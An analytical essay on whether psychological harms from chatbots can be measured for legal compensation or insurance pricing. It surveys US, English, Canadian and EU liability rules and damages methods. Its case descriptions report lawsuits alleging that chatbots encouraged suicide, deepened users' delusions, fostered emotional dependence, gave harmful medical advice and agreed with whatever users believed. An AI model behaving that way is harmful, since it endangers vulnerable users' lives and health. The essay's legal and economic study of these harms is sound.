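# Can psychological harms from conversational AI be measured well enough to price or compensate?

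## What has to be known before a psychological harm can be paid for or priced?

Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended conversations in ordinary language. It includes general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps, which play the part of a friend or partner, and most people call all of them chatbots. Since 2024, users and bereaved families have sued the makers over suicides, delusions, emotional dependence and dangerous advice. It is unclear whether anyone can measure such harms well enough for a court to compensate them or an insurer to price them, and events in late 2026 have made the question pressing. At least eight US states are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accusing it of encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves, among other things (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). In North Carolina, parents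 sued Google over a 13-year-old who had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI (Love, *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, 2026). Insurers are filing to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from liability policies (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A European Union directive on defective products covers software and "medically recognised damage to psychological health", and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

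That European phrase covers less than it seems to. Psychological harm, in the broad sense, is lasting damage to a person's mental health or functioning, whether or not it has a diagnosis. A psychiatric injury is a medically recognised mental condition that a clinician can diagnose. Someone who has been wretched and withdrawn for six months has suffered psychological harm but may not have a psychiatric injury, in which case the directive offers no compensation.

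### Four kinds of harm

The complaints about chatbots fall into four groups, and they differ a good deal in what they leave behind as evidence.

Acute crisis means self-harm, suicide or an emergency admission to hospital. In the case behind CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The two sides will fight over the cause, but hardly over whether the death happened or on what date. A coroner or an emergency department normally records such an event for its own purposes, before anybody has thought of suing. (Self-harm that a teenager hides from everyone is the exception, and it leaves no record at all.)

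A delusion is a fixed false belief, and mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and reckless decisions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* concerns a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened the delusions he shared with it and then encouraged him to attempt suicide. Records of such episodes are patchy. Someone may end up in a hospital or a police station, or may lose their savings and marriage without any doctor hearing of it, and either way the episode has no clear start date. The conversation log can fill some of these gaps because it may show a belief growing message by message, which psychiatrists rarely get to see. The California case also involves two kinds of harm, since the suicide attempt is an acute crisis and the period before it is a delusion, and a claimant may want compensation for both.

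Dependence and distress are the hardest harms to document. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the person cannot easily reduce and that displaces relationships or daily functioning. A typical case is someone who talks to a companion app for hours every evening, has stopped seeing friends, and has tried to cut down and failed. Distress can also arise when the company changes or withdraws the companion. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which users grew as attached to AI companions as to people and reported significant distress when the software's behaviour changed. Usually no outsider records any of this, so the evidence is the person's own account, perhaps a questionnaire, and the company's log of hours spent.

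Distress of this sort occasionally turns into an event. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected 18 reported cases of severe harm. In one, a 35-year-old man's grief at a change in the service became delusional, and he turned on his family and the police. They picked three cases for each of six conditions, so the collection illustrates what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

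The last group is harmful advice, where the chatbot gives wrong information or bad instructions and the person acts on them. A man in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* alleges that this happened with his psychiatric treatment. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that the chatbot's medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In a case like his, there can be good evidence of both the advice and the injury, because the advice is in the transcript and the embolism is in the hospital notes. The injury is easier to show because it is mainly physical. If bad advice has only made an existing depression worse, the injury is much less clear, even though the transcript still shows the advice.

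### Five things to be known

Compensating or pricing a psychological harm from a chatbot depends on knowing five facts, and a gap in any of them can prevent payment or make the price wrong.

1. The harm occurred. For a suicide attempt, a hospital note settles this. For dependence, somebody has to tell a harm apart from ordinary unhappiness, and insurers have long doubted that anybody can. Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, a 2026 law review article, traces their reluctance to cover mental harm to injuries that are intangible and often impossible to verify, and to the fear that people will claim for an illness when they are "actually suffering from life". Henson thinks the fear overblown, and notes that courts already trust juries to judge evidence of this sort.

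2. How severe it is, and for how long. Two weeks of poor sleep and a lost year of school are both harms. Without some scale on which to place them, nobody can say that one deserves more than the other, or by how much.

3. The chatbot caused it. This splits into general causation, which asks whether an exposure can cause the harm in people at all, and specific causation, which asks whether it did so in this particular person. On the general question, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, found no clear evidence that using a chatbot causes any particular mental health issue. They put this down partly to a lack of systematic studies, so it is a report of ignorance more than of safety. They also point to studies in which people who are already vulnerable use AI more heavily, which means that a simple comparison of heavy and light users would mislead.

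4. What it is worth. Therapy bills and lost wages come with paperwork. Suffering and lost enjoyment of life do not, and the money that courts award for them, known as non-economic damages, has no market price behind it.

5. How often it happens per unit of use. The unit is what insurers call the exposure base, for example a year of one person's use or an hour of conversation. The choice matters. One customer asks for recipes twice a week and another talks to a companion until two in the morning, and a count per user treats them as the same risk.

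OpenAI has estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues calculate to be roughly 490,000 people. This figure does not reliably establish even the first of these facts, because the signs come from conversations and no clinician has examined the users. Some of them would also have been ill that week without a chatbot, so multiplying the figure by the cost of a psychiatric admission would give an enormous bill that includes illness the chatbot did not cause.

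The 0.07% figure is the share of users who show signs in a given week, whenever the trouble started, so it is not a rate of new cases. If each affected person appears in four weekly counts before the signs fade, new cases arise at 0.07% ÷ 4 per week, or about 0.9% of users a year. If each person appears in all 52 counts, the yearly rate is 0.07%. The published figure is consistent with both yearly rates, though one is thirteen times the other.

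### What a court, an insurer and a regulator each need

A court needs the first four facts about one person, the claimant. The claimant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities (American lawyers say "by a preponderance of the evidence"), which means showing that the allegation is more likely true than not. The award does not depend on how common the harm is. A claimant could win even if a chatbot had never hurt anyone else, although it would be much harder to convince a judge that chatbots can cause such harm without evidence of other cases.

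Under the European directive, claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but where that is excessively difficult a court may accept proof that the defect is a likely cause. A settlement avoids the need for this proof. Fortune reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion, ending a trial over teenage social media addiction. A negotiated sum like this reflects what each side feared from a verdict as well as what anyone had proved.

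An insurer covering a chatbot company needs to estimate how many claims to expect and what they will cost on average, but it doesn't need to know in advance which users will be harmed. It can tolerate errors in individual cases that would be unacceptable in court, because overpayments and underpayments can cancel out across the pool. The greater problem is errors that all go in the same direction. If juries come to treat every disturbing transcript as proof that the chatbot caused the harm, each claim will cost more than the insurer planned for, and a larger pool will increase the total loss.

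The insurer has to predict how claimants and courts will behave, so it could in principle price a harm that science has not established, provided that courts awarded compensation for it at a steady rate. It also pays for lawyers, so a claim that the chatbot maker wins can still be expensive for its insurer. Henson cites a case in which an oil company's defence alone cost more than $100 million.

A safety regulator needs much less than either, only a credible signal that something may be wrong. In the United States, for example, companies that test new drugs must quickly report serious and unexpected reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials*, in 1997 the FDA expected a report whenever a causal link could not be ruled out, and since 2010 it has asked for evidence that suggests one. The newer standard is stricter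 but still far short of "more likely than not".

American judges have drawn this contrast in their rulings. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) collects examples, including one in which the court explained that the FDA uses a lower standard because of its "prophylactic role" of reducing the public's exposure before harm occurs. The rulings are real, although the lawyers who write the blog defend drug companies and have an interest in keeping regulators' warnings away from juries.

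Governments are already regulating chatbots on this lower standard of evidence. New York is putting new limits on how companion chatbots may behave with children, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York State Bans 'Unsafe' Chatbots for Kids*, and the state did not need a verdict in anyone's favour to do so. But Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and they cite evidence that specialist chatbots bring small to moderate improvements in depression. An order to change or withdraw a companion app may itself cause the distress that users report when a companion changes.

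### Pure premium

Insurers combine cost and frequency in a single figure. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure. Severity, in an insurer's vocabulary, is the average cost of a claim; it is an amount of money, and should not be confused with how ill somebody is. The pure premium is the two multiplied together:

pure premium = frequency × severity

Suppose two in every 10,000 customers of a ladder rental firm bring a claim each year, and the average claim costs $50,000. The pure premium, which covers only the expected loss, is 2/10,000 × $50,000 = $10 per customer per year. The insurer adds its expenses and profit to get the price it charges.

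Ten dollars per customer covers the claims only on average. If claims arrive independently, a pool of 10,000 customers will have no claims in about one year in seven. In about one year in nineteen it will have five or more, costing at least $250,000 when the insurer has collected only $100,000. With a million customers, the insurer expects 200 claims, and in most years the count will fall within about 7% of that.

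This sum relies heavily on ladder accidents being independent, meaning that one customer's fall does not make another's more likely. By contrast, millions of people talk to the same chatbot, and a single faulty update reaches them all at once. Insurers call the danger of many claims from one cause accumulation risk. In October 2026, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that his industry needs to better understand how AI risks aggregate (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

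Doyle also spoke of "very limited claim activity to date", which may be the bigger obstacle to pricing. The ladder firm's insurer can get both of its numbers from past claims. An insurer of chatbots would have to multiply three estimates: the rate of new harm per user-year, the share of harmed people who bring a claim, and the average cost of a claim, which depends on how often courts accept that the chatbot was the cause. The errors would multiply too, so if each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, a pure premium estimated at $10 might really be anything from $1.25 to $80.

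## When does the law compensate mental harm without a physical injury?

To set a price, an insurer needs to know the average cost of a claim, which depends partly on how many claims the courts will consider. Courts rarely refuse to consider a bodily injury, but someone whose only injury is mental must meet extra requirements, most of which judges devised for accidents with trains, cars and horses.

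In Mitchell v. Rochester Railway Company (1896), a streetcar's horses swerved so close to a pregnant woman that she was standing between their heads when they stopped, and she miscarried. New York's highest court rejected her claim because the horses had not touched her, and the judges predicted a flood of lawsuits over injuries that people could easily fake. The US Supreme Court gave similar reasons for restricting such claims in Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Gottshall (1994), citing the risk of trivial suits, fraud that juries cannot detect, and liability with no predictable limit.

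Fraud is probably less of a worry with chatbots because the company usually holds a time-stamped record of what the user typed. A claimant can't easily invent a year of conversations later, though the record is much better evidence of use than of suffering. Requiring harm to be serious would exclude most trivial claims. The number of possible claimants is a bigger problem than it was on the railways. A train crash hurts the passengers and shocks a few onlookers, whereas ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, according to figures used by Bengio and colleagues. If one in a thousand could sue for distress, a single company would face 700,000 claimants.

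### The American filters

State courts make most American tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), so the rules vary from state to state. A hypothetical case makes them easier to compare. A 26-year-old woman has talked to a companion app for about five hours most evenings for a year. She has stopped seeing her friends, dropped out of a training course, and twice deleted the app and reinstalled it within days. She has no diagnosis and no bodily injury.

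Under the old impact rule applied in Mitchell, she loses because nothing touched her. Judges who disliked the rule stretched the meaning of "impact". In Christy Brothers Circus v. Turnage (Georgia, 1928), a woman won because a circus horse had defecated in her lap. New York abandoned the rule in 1961, but Florida keeps a version with exceptions. Florida's supreme court made one in Gracey v. Eaker (2002), letting a couple sue a psychotherapist who had told each of them what the other had said in confidence. People tell companion apps similar things. But that exception rested on a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality, and she isn't complaining that the app disclosed her secrets.

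Many states stopped requiring a physical impact and required bodily symptoms instead. In Daley v. LaCroix (1970), a Michigan case, a car hit a utility pole and set off an electrical explosion in a nearby house. Sudden weight loss and extreme nervousness were enough to meet the requirement. Our user might meet it too if she has lost sleep or weight. This is an odd way to sort claims, since mental harm can disrupt a person's life for a year without causing bodily symptoms.

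The zone-of-danger rule lets people recover for fright if the defendant's carelessness put them at immediate risk of physical harm. The Supreme Court adopted it for railway workers in Gottshall. In the same decision, it considered the claim of a worker named Carlisle, who had worked 12- to 15-hour shifts for weeks at a time, developed insomnia and depression, and then had a breakdown. The court rejected his claim because his work had not put him in physical danger. Carlisle's is probably the closest of the leading American cases to our user's, since his harm also built up slowly without an accident, and she would lose under this rule too.

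Other rules protect close relatives who witness an accident. In Dillon v. Legg (1968), a mother saw a car kill her small daughter. California's supreme court let her sue although she had been in no danger herself, and it told lower courts to consider how near the witness was, whether she saw the accident directly, and how closely she was related to the victim. Lower courts applied these guidelines broadly, and in Thing v. La Chusa (1989) the same court turned them into strict requirements. The mother in that case was nearby when a car hit her son, but she neither saw nor heard it, and she lost. This rule can help only our user's family, and it won't help them much. Her mother has watched a slow decline, not an accident. A parent whose child dies by suicide after months of chatbot conversations will usually learn of it afterwards, and so has no claim under Thing for their own shock.

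Our user has a better chance under the direct-victim rule. In Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and had her tell her husband, and the marriage broke down. California's supreme court let the husband sue for distress alone, reasoning that the doctor's carelessness was directed at him too. The court later narrowed the rule to cases where the defendant breached a duty that it had assumed, that the law imposed, or that arose from its relationship with the plaintiff. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law judges often follow, has a similar rule for activities and relationships in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. Traditional examples are funeral homes that mishandle a body and messengers who wrongly report a death.

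Our user could argue that a company enters this kind of relationship when it sells a friend who is always available. Messages such as "I care about you" would be good evidence for her. The company would reply that it sells entertainment software on written terms, and that a reasonable person could cope with it, as most of its customers do. Her claim would probably depend on which description the judge accepts.

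Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires neither physical impact nor danger. The claimant must show that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that the defendant intended to cause severe distress or was reckless about causing it, and that the distress was severe. Conduct that would otherwise be merely unkind can qualify as outrageous if the defendant knew that the victim was unusually vulnerable. A company would face some risk of liability if its own systems had flagged our user as dependent and it kept sending her messages about how much her companion missed her. Without evidence of that kind she is likely to lose, because judges seldom find it outrageous to design a product that people use too much.

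### Whether the claimant needs a diagnosis

English courts require someone suing in negligence for purely mental harm to have a recognised psychiatric illness. They do not compensate misery without such an illness, however long it lasts. Our user does not meet this requirement unless a psychiatrist finds that she has had an illness such as depression all along.

Besides requiring a diagnosis, English judges distinguish between primary victims, who were directly involved, and secondary victims, who suffered because of what happened to somebody else. In Page v Smith (1995), a driver came out of a moderate collision with no bodily injury, but a chronic fatigue condition that had been in remission returned. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that since the other driver could foresee bodily injury, he could be liable for the illness even if nobody could have foreseen it. This helps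 claimants with an existing condition, such as the Californian with bipolar disorder. But the ruling depends on bodily injury being foreseeable, which for a chatbot probably means the user had given some sign of self-harm.

Workplace cases offer another route to compensation. In Walker v Northumberland County Council (1995), a social services manager had a breakdown from overwork, returned to much the same load, and had another. The High Court held the council liable for the second breakdown because the first had made it foreseeable. A chatbot company that has detected a crisis in a user's messages has a similar warning. However, every English employer owes its staff a duty of care, and it is less clear that the company owes one to the user.

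Relatives of the victim find it even harder to get compensation. According to *The Supreme Court looks de Novo at Secondary Victim claims* (Lloyd and Bagot, 2024), English common law generally compensates only the victim, except in fatal accident claims and claims by secondary victims. Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police (1991), which arose from the crush at the Hillsborough football stadium, set the requirements for secondary victims. They needed a close tie of love and affection with the victim, had to be near the event in time and space, and had to perceive it with their own senses. Relatives who had watched the crush on television lost their claims.

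The UK Supreme Court tightened the rule on secondary victims in Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024). By six to one, it required the claimant to have witnessed an accident, meaning an unexpected or unintended event that injures the victim by violent external means (Devereux Chambers, *Supreme Court hand down Judgment in Secondary Victim Case*). The claimants lost because they had watched relatives die of medical conditions that doctors had carelessly left untreated, which did not count as accidents. The court did drop an older requirement of sudden shock. Dove (2024), in *Psychiatric Illness and Clinical Negligence*, welcomed the clarity of a ruling that restricts who can claim. On this test, a mother who watches her son become psychotic over six weeks of chatbot use has no claim for her own illness.

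Canada no longer requires a diagnosis. In Saadati v Moorhead (2017), a car hit a man's truck, and friends and relatives testified that he had become sullen and withdrawn. The trial judge awarded him C$100,000 on their evidence, an appeal court cancelled the award because he had no diagnosis, and the Supreme Court of Canada restored it. Claimants must still show a "serious and prolonged" injury that goes beyond the upsets of ordinary life (McCarthy Tétrault, *The Supreme Court concludes there is no need to prove psychiatric illness*). They must also prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Hawes 2017, *Mental Injury and Negligence Law*). Our user could plausibly meet the Canadian test for damage, with her friends and the training college as witnesses.

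The Canadian judges reasoned that claimants with physical injuries don't have to produce a diagnostic label, and that the ordinary elements of negligence, applied strictly, were enough to prevent unlimited liability (Law Times' *No necessary relationship between reasonably foreseeable mental injury and diagnostic classification*). The English rule of requiring a diagnosis has the advantage that a clinician's opinion is a check on the claimant's word. But it is a poor way to exclude trivial harm, because a mild phobia can have a diagnosis while distress that disrupts someone's life for a year may not.

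For an insurer, the two rules differ mainly in how many people could claim. A diagnosis requirement limits claims to people a clinician would diagnose, and psychiatric surveys can at least estimate their number. Under the Canadian rule, the number depends on what judges consider serious, which no survey measures.

### The European directive

The European Union's new *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. A correction in May 2026 moved the cut-off a day earlier, so the rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The directive's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, say that the rules cover software used over the internet and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers (Council of the European Union (2024)).

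The directive covers psychological damage only if it is medically recognised. A recital adds that a professional must have certified the damage, that it must affect the victim's general state of health, and that it could require therapy. The recital also refers to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, whose current edition has an entry for gaming disorder and a residual category for other addictive behaviours, but no entry for dependence on a chatbot. Our user therefore needs a clinician willing to use the residual category or diagnose another illness, and a court that accepts the diagnosis.

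She could get help with the rest of her case. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include her conversation logs and its internal safety tests. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if she shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered.

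The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. According to a recital, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases (European Union), of which there are few so far. If disclosure does not help the claimant enough, she can use the lighter standard for excessively difficult cases, which covers both defect and causation. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

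None of the presumptions applies to the damage. The directive makes it much easier to prove a defect and causation but leaves the diagnosis requirement unchanged, so it helps a person with certified psychosis far more than it helps our user.

Companies cannot contract out of this liability, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. They have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A companion app maker might have used this defence fairly convincingly in 2022, but the lawsuits and studies since then have made that harder.

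Older chatbots remain under the 1985 directive until somebody modifies them substantially. A software update, or an AI system's continuous learning, can count as such a modification. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. A company that replaces its model every few months may argue that its assessment foresaw those changes. I expect early cases to depend on whether updates count as substantial modifications, since the most popular chatbots were on the market well before the cut-off.

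The directive also has to become national law, because an EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. By the summer of 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Compensation may also continue to differ between countries, since each decides whether to compensate pain and suffering at all. Finland and Sweden have proposed looser wording for "excessive difficulties", which could let more claimants use the presumptions, if the directive permits it.

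The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. European lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### When the harm comes from advice

The pastor who says ChatGPT's advice led him to put off medical care has a bodily injury, so the limits on claims for mental harm do not affect him. His claim is difficult instead because it is based on words.

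A doctor who gave him the same advice would face a claim for professional negligence, in which a court compares the doctor's conduct with that of a competent member of the profession. That claim normally requires a professional and a patient. A chatbot has no licence, and its maker will deny practising medicine. Some products undermine that denial. Henson notes that Character AI, a companion company, offers characters that play therapists.

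A defendant need not be a professional to be liable for negligent misstatement. In the leading English case, Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), a bank gave a careless reference for one of its customers. The claimant must have reasonably relied on someone who took responsibility for the statement, and the bank was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility. Disclaimers work less well when the result is bodily injury. In Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within thirty minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage, and the Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable. The receptionist was not a clinician, but the trust already owed the man a duty as a patient. American courts recognise a similar claim for physical harm from careless false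 information, provided that it was reasonable to rely on it. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is partly meant to make reliance look unreasonable, though a company weakens that argument if it also advertises how well its chatbot answers health questions.

Under product liability, the pastor would not have to prove carelessness, but courts have long refused to treat information as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a US appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it. The court suggested, however, that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be different. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A recital in the new directive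 also excludes information, and the content of digital files, from the concept of a product.

A court could treat a chatbot's answer like the horseradish column or like a malfunction. The company can argue that a wrong sentence is information, whoever or whatever wrote it. The claimant can argue that nobody published the sentence, that the software generated it when it ran, and that the directive is aimed at damage that software causes "through its execution". The claimant's argument seems stronger to me for design choices, such as a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. The newspaper case is a difficult precedent for a claimant harmed by a single wrong dose in an otherwise sound answer.

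American judges are moving towards this distinction. Henson writes that judges long dismissed claims over algorithms early, but have recently been more willing to let them go further. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), which concerned the death of a 14-year-old, a federal judge allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed in it.

American companies have two further defences that are hard to use together. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post, while the First Amendment protects a speaker's own speech. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), an appeals court held that the platform's recommendations were its own speech and therefore outside Section 230. A chatbot company that claims its output as protected speech likewise gives up the argument that the words are somebody else's.

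If bad advice worsened a claimant's depression but caused no physical injury, the claimant must show both that the law holds the company responsible for the advice and that the injury meets the legal requirements for mental harm claims.

### Suicide and the chain of responsibility

Courts long treated suicide as the victim's own free act, which broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. In Scheffer v. Railroad Company (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision killed himself eight months later, and the US Supreme Court held that the railroad was not responsible for his death.

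Courts have since weakened the rule in several ways. One exception applies when the defendant's wrong caused an impulse to suicide that the person could not resist. In Fuller v. Preis (1974), New York's highest court let a jury decide whether this exception applied to a surgeon who developed seizures after a car accident and killed himself seven months later. Another exception covers defendants with a duty to prevent suicide, traditionally hospitals and jails. Maryland's highest court extended the duty to schools in Eisel v. Board of Education (1991), where counsellors had heard that a 13-year-old meant to kill herself and did not tell her father. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), California's highest court refused to impose the duty on pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man, because they were not therapists.

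Like the school, a chatbot company may have received a plain statement of suicidal intent, in this case in writing, but like the pastors, it is not a clinician and has no custody of anybody. Many of the families, however, allege more than a failure to help. They say the chatbot encouraged the suicide or deepened the despair behind it, and a defendant who helped to create a danger does not need a special relationship with the victim to owe a duty of care. The question is then whether the company could foresee the death, and a transcript full of suicidal messages is strong evidence that it could.

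English courts have gone further. In Reeves v Commissioner of Police (1999), officers left open a hatch in the cell door of a prisoner they knew to be a suicide risk, and he used it to hang himself. The House of Lords held that the police could not use the suicide as a defence, because they had a duty to prevent it, but it halved the damages because the man was of sound mind. In Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008), a factory worker developed severe depression after a machine injured his head, and he killed himself nearly six years later. His employer was liable for the death. The European directive has no special rule for suicide, but it lets courts reduce or refuse compensation where the injured person was also at fault. National judges will have to decide whether someone whose illness the product made worse was at fault.

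### Which kinds of harm get through

Meeting these requirements establishes only that the law recognises the injury and allows a claim against the defendant. The claimant still has to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

| Harm | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | Passes if there is death or bodily injury, and if the suicide was foreseeable or the company had a duty to prevent it. Relatives' own shock rarely passes. | Passes, if the company owed the user a duty of care. Relatives' own psychiatric illness rarely passes. | Passes, with a possible reduction for the victim's own fault. |
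| Delusion or mania | Depends on the state. Bodily symptoms or a special relationship may be enough. | A diagnosis meets the injury requirement, but the duty of care is uncertain. | Passes with medical certification. |
| Dependence and distress | Mostly fails. The best chances are the direct-victim rule and intentional infliction. | Fails without a diagnosis. | Fails without medical certification. |
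| Harmful advice | Bodily injury passes, but the company may say that the words are speech. Worsened mental illness must also pass the mental-harm filters. | Passes for bodily or diagnosed injury if the company owed a duty and reliance was reasonable. | The injury passes if it is bodily or medically certified, but the exclusion of information may defeat the claim. |

Distress that accompanies a bodily injury is generally compensable even where distress alone is not, so the same person can move between rows of the table. If our user cuts herself and the court accepts that the app caused it, she can claim for both the wound and the accompanying distress. If she deletes the app a week earlier, after the same year of distress but with no injury, she will probably get nothing in New York, London or Berlin.

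## How is mental suffering turned into a sum of money?

Once a court accepts that a claimant has a compensable mental injury, someone has to decide how much to award. Courts, governments and economists value suffering in very different ways, and their methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same person.

This section uses an invented claimant, a 34-year-old office manager in England who was diagnosed with moderate depression. His depression lasted 18 months (548 days), he was off work for six of them, and he has since recovered. He takes home £30,000 a year, so he lost £15,000 in pay, and he spent £4,000 on therapy. A court that held a chatbot company liable would normally award him that £19,000 however it valued his suffering. Unless stated otherwise, the sums below are for the suffering alone, and dollars are converted at an assumed $1.30 to the pound.

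### Juries, and the numbers lawyers give them

American juries set non-economic damages with very little guidance. California's model instruction tells jurors that no fixed standard exists and that they must use their judgment and common sense. Judges can reduce an extreme award afterwards. New York's appeals judges compare an award with those in similar cases, but the jury doesn't see the comparison.

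So nobody can calculate what a jury would award the office manager. A Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million in compensation in a trial over social media addiction, but one verdict isn't enough to set a scale for other cases.

Jurors who lack a scale are easily swayed by whatever number they hear. Chapman and Bornstein (1996), in *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, gave mock jurors the same case, in which a woman blamed a contraceptive pill for her ovarian cancer, and varied the sum she requested. The average award was about $990 when she asked for $100, $36,000 when she asked for $20,000, and $440,000 when she asked for $5 million.

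One method is to set a price for a day of suffering and multiply it by the number of days. At £25 a day, the office manager's 548 days of depression come to £13,700. His lawyer might argue that a day of depression is at least as bad as a day at work and use his daily pay of about £82, which gives about £45,000. At £200 a day, the total is £109,600. New Jersey's supreme court rejected this kind of argument in Botta v. Brunner (1958), reasoning that no evidence can support the daily rate. California's supreme court allowed it in Beagle v. Vasold (1966), reasoning that jurors have to turn pain into money somehow.

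Lawyers and insurers negotiating a settlement often multiply the medical bills instead, typically by between 1.5 and 5. That gives the office manager £6,000 to £20,000. The method works reasonably well for broken bones, because worse injuries usually cost more to treat. With depression, the bill depends heavily on whether the person could find or afford a therapist. If he had spent 18 months on a waiting list for free treatment, he would have suffered more but received nothing under the formula.

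Studies of real verdicts suggest that jury awards are only loosely related to the severity of the injury. *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort* (Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein, 1989) analysed awards from Florida and the Kansas City area, grading each injury by severity. Severity explained about two-fifths of the variation in awards, and the largest award within a grade could be scores of times the smallest. Some of that gap reflects real differences between people that a severity grade misses, so the gap overstates how arbitrary juries are.

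### Brackets built from past awards

England largely took these decisions away from juries. In Ward v James (1965), the Court of Appeal held that judges should normally assess damages for personal injury, partly so that similar injuries would receive similar sums. Judges now consult the Judicial College Guidelines, which give a range of awards for each type of injury. The editors aim to reflect the awards judges currently make, according to Moore Barlow's *The Judicial College Guidelines and its role in personal injury claims*.

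The 18th edition came out on 9 April 2026, and Clyde & Co's *New 18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines for general damages* puts the general increase at 8.3%, in line with retail prices. AvMA's *Can damages be recovered for mental harm?*, by a charity for patients harmed in medical accidents, lists the four psychiatric brackets in the 17th edition. Raising them by the exact figure of 8.26% gives roughly:

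| Psychiatric injury | 18th edition |
|---|---|
| Less severe | £2,040 to £7,740 |
| Moderate | £7,740 to £25,190 |
| Moderately severe | £25,190 to £72,450 |
| Severe | £72,450 to £152,900 |

The judge chooses a bracket by considering six factors: how well the person copes with life, education and work; the effect on relationships; how far treatment would succeed; future vulnerability; the prognosis; and whether the person sought medical help. The moderate bracket is for people who had real problems of this kind but had improved markedly by trial and have a good prognosis. The office manager fits this bracket, and its midpoint is £16,465.

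Real cases can be harder to place in a bracket. In *Kawsar v MPS* (2026), a former detective had developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression after working on a child abuse case. The court held the Metropolitan Police liable only for making her illness worse later, when her managers repeatedly ignored medical advice about what work she could do. Her barrister argued for £30,580, the top of the moderate bracket in the separate PTSD list. The judge preferred the general psychiatric list because the police had not caused the original PTSD. He acknowledged an argument for the moderately severe bracket, but chose the very top of the moderate bracket and awarded £25,000.

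The detective's lost earnings and pension came to about £294,000, nearly twelve times the award for suffering. The judge left some of the figures behind that total for the lawyers to update. When someone loses a career, errors in valuing their suffering affect the compensation much less than errors in predicting how long they would have worked.

The brackets don't bind judges (Folan, Allchorne and Fuller, *18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines published*, 2026), and lawyers can still argue from individual past cases. But Doughty Street Chambers' *Stress at Work Seminar* (2024) warned that unusually low or high awards are often the ones that get reported, so estimates of the spread based on published cases will tend to be too wide.

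The best evidence that brackets make awards less variable is an experiment by Saks and colleagues (1997), *Reducing Variability in Civil Jury Awards*, which asked mock jurors to value injuries of low, medium and high severity. Some jurors had no guidance, while others received a cap, an average of past awards, a range, or examples. Ranges and examples made the awards more consistent. A cap tended to make awards for less serious injuries larger and more variable, probably because jurors treated the maximum as a hint about how much to award.

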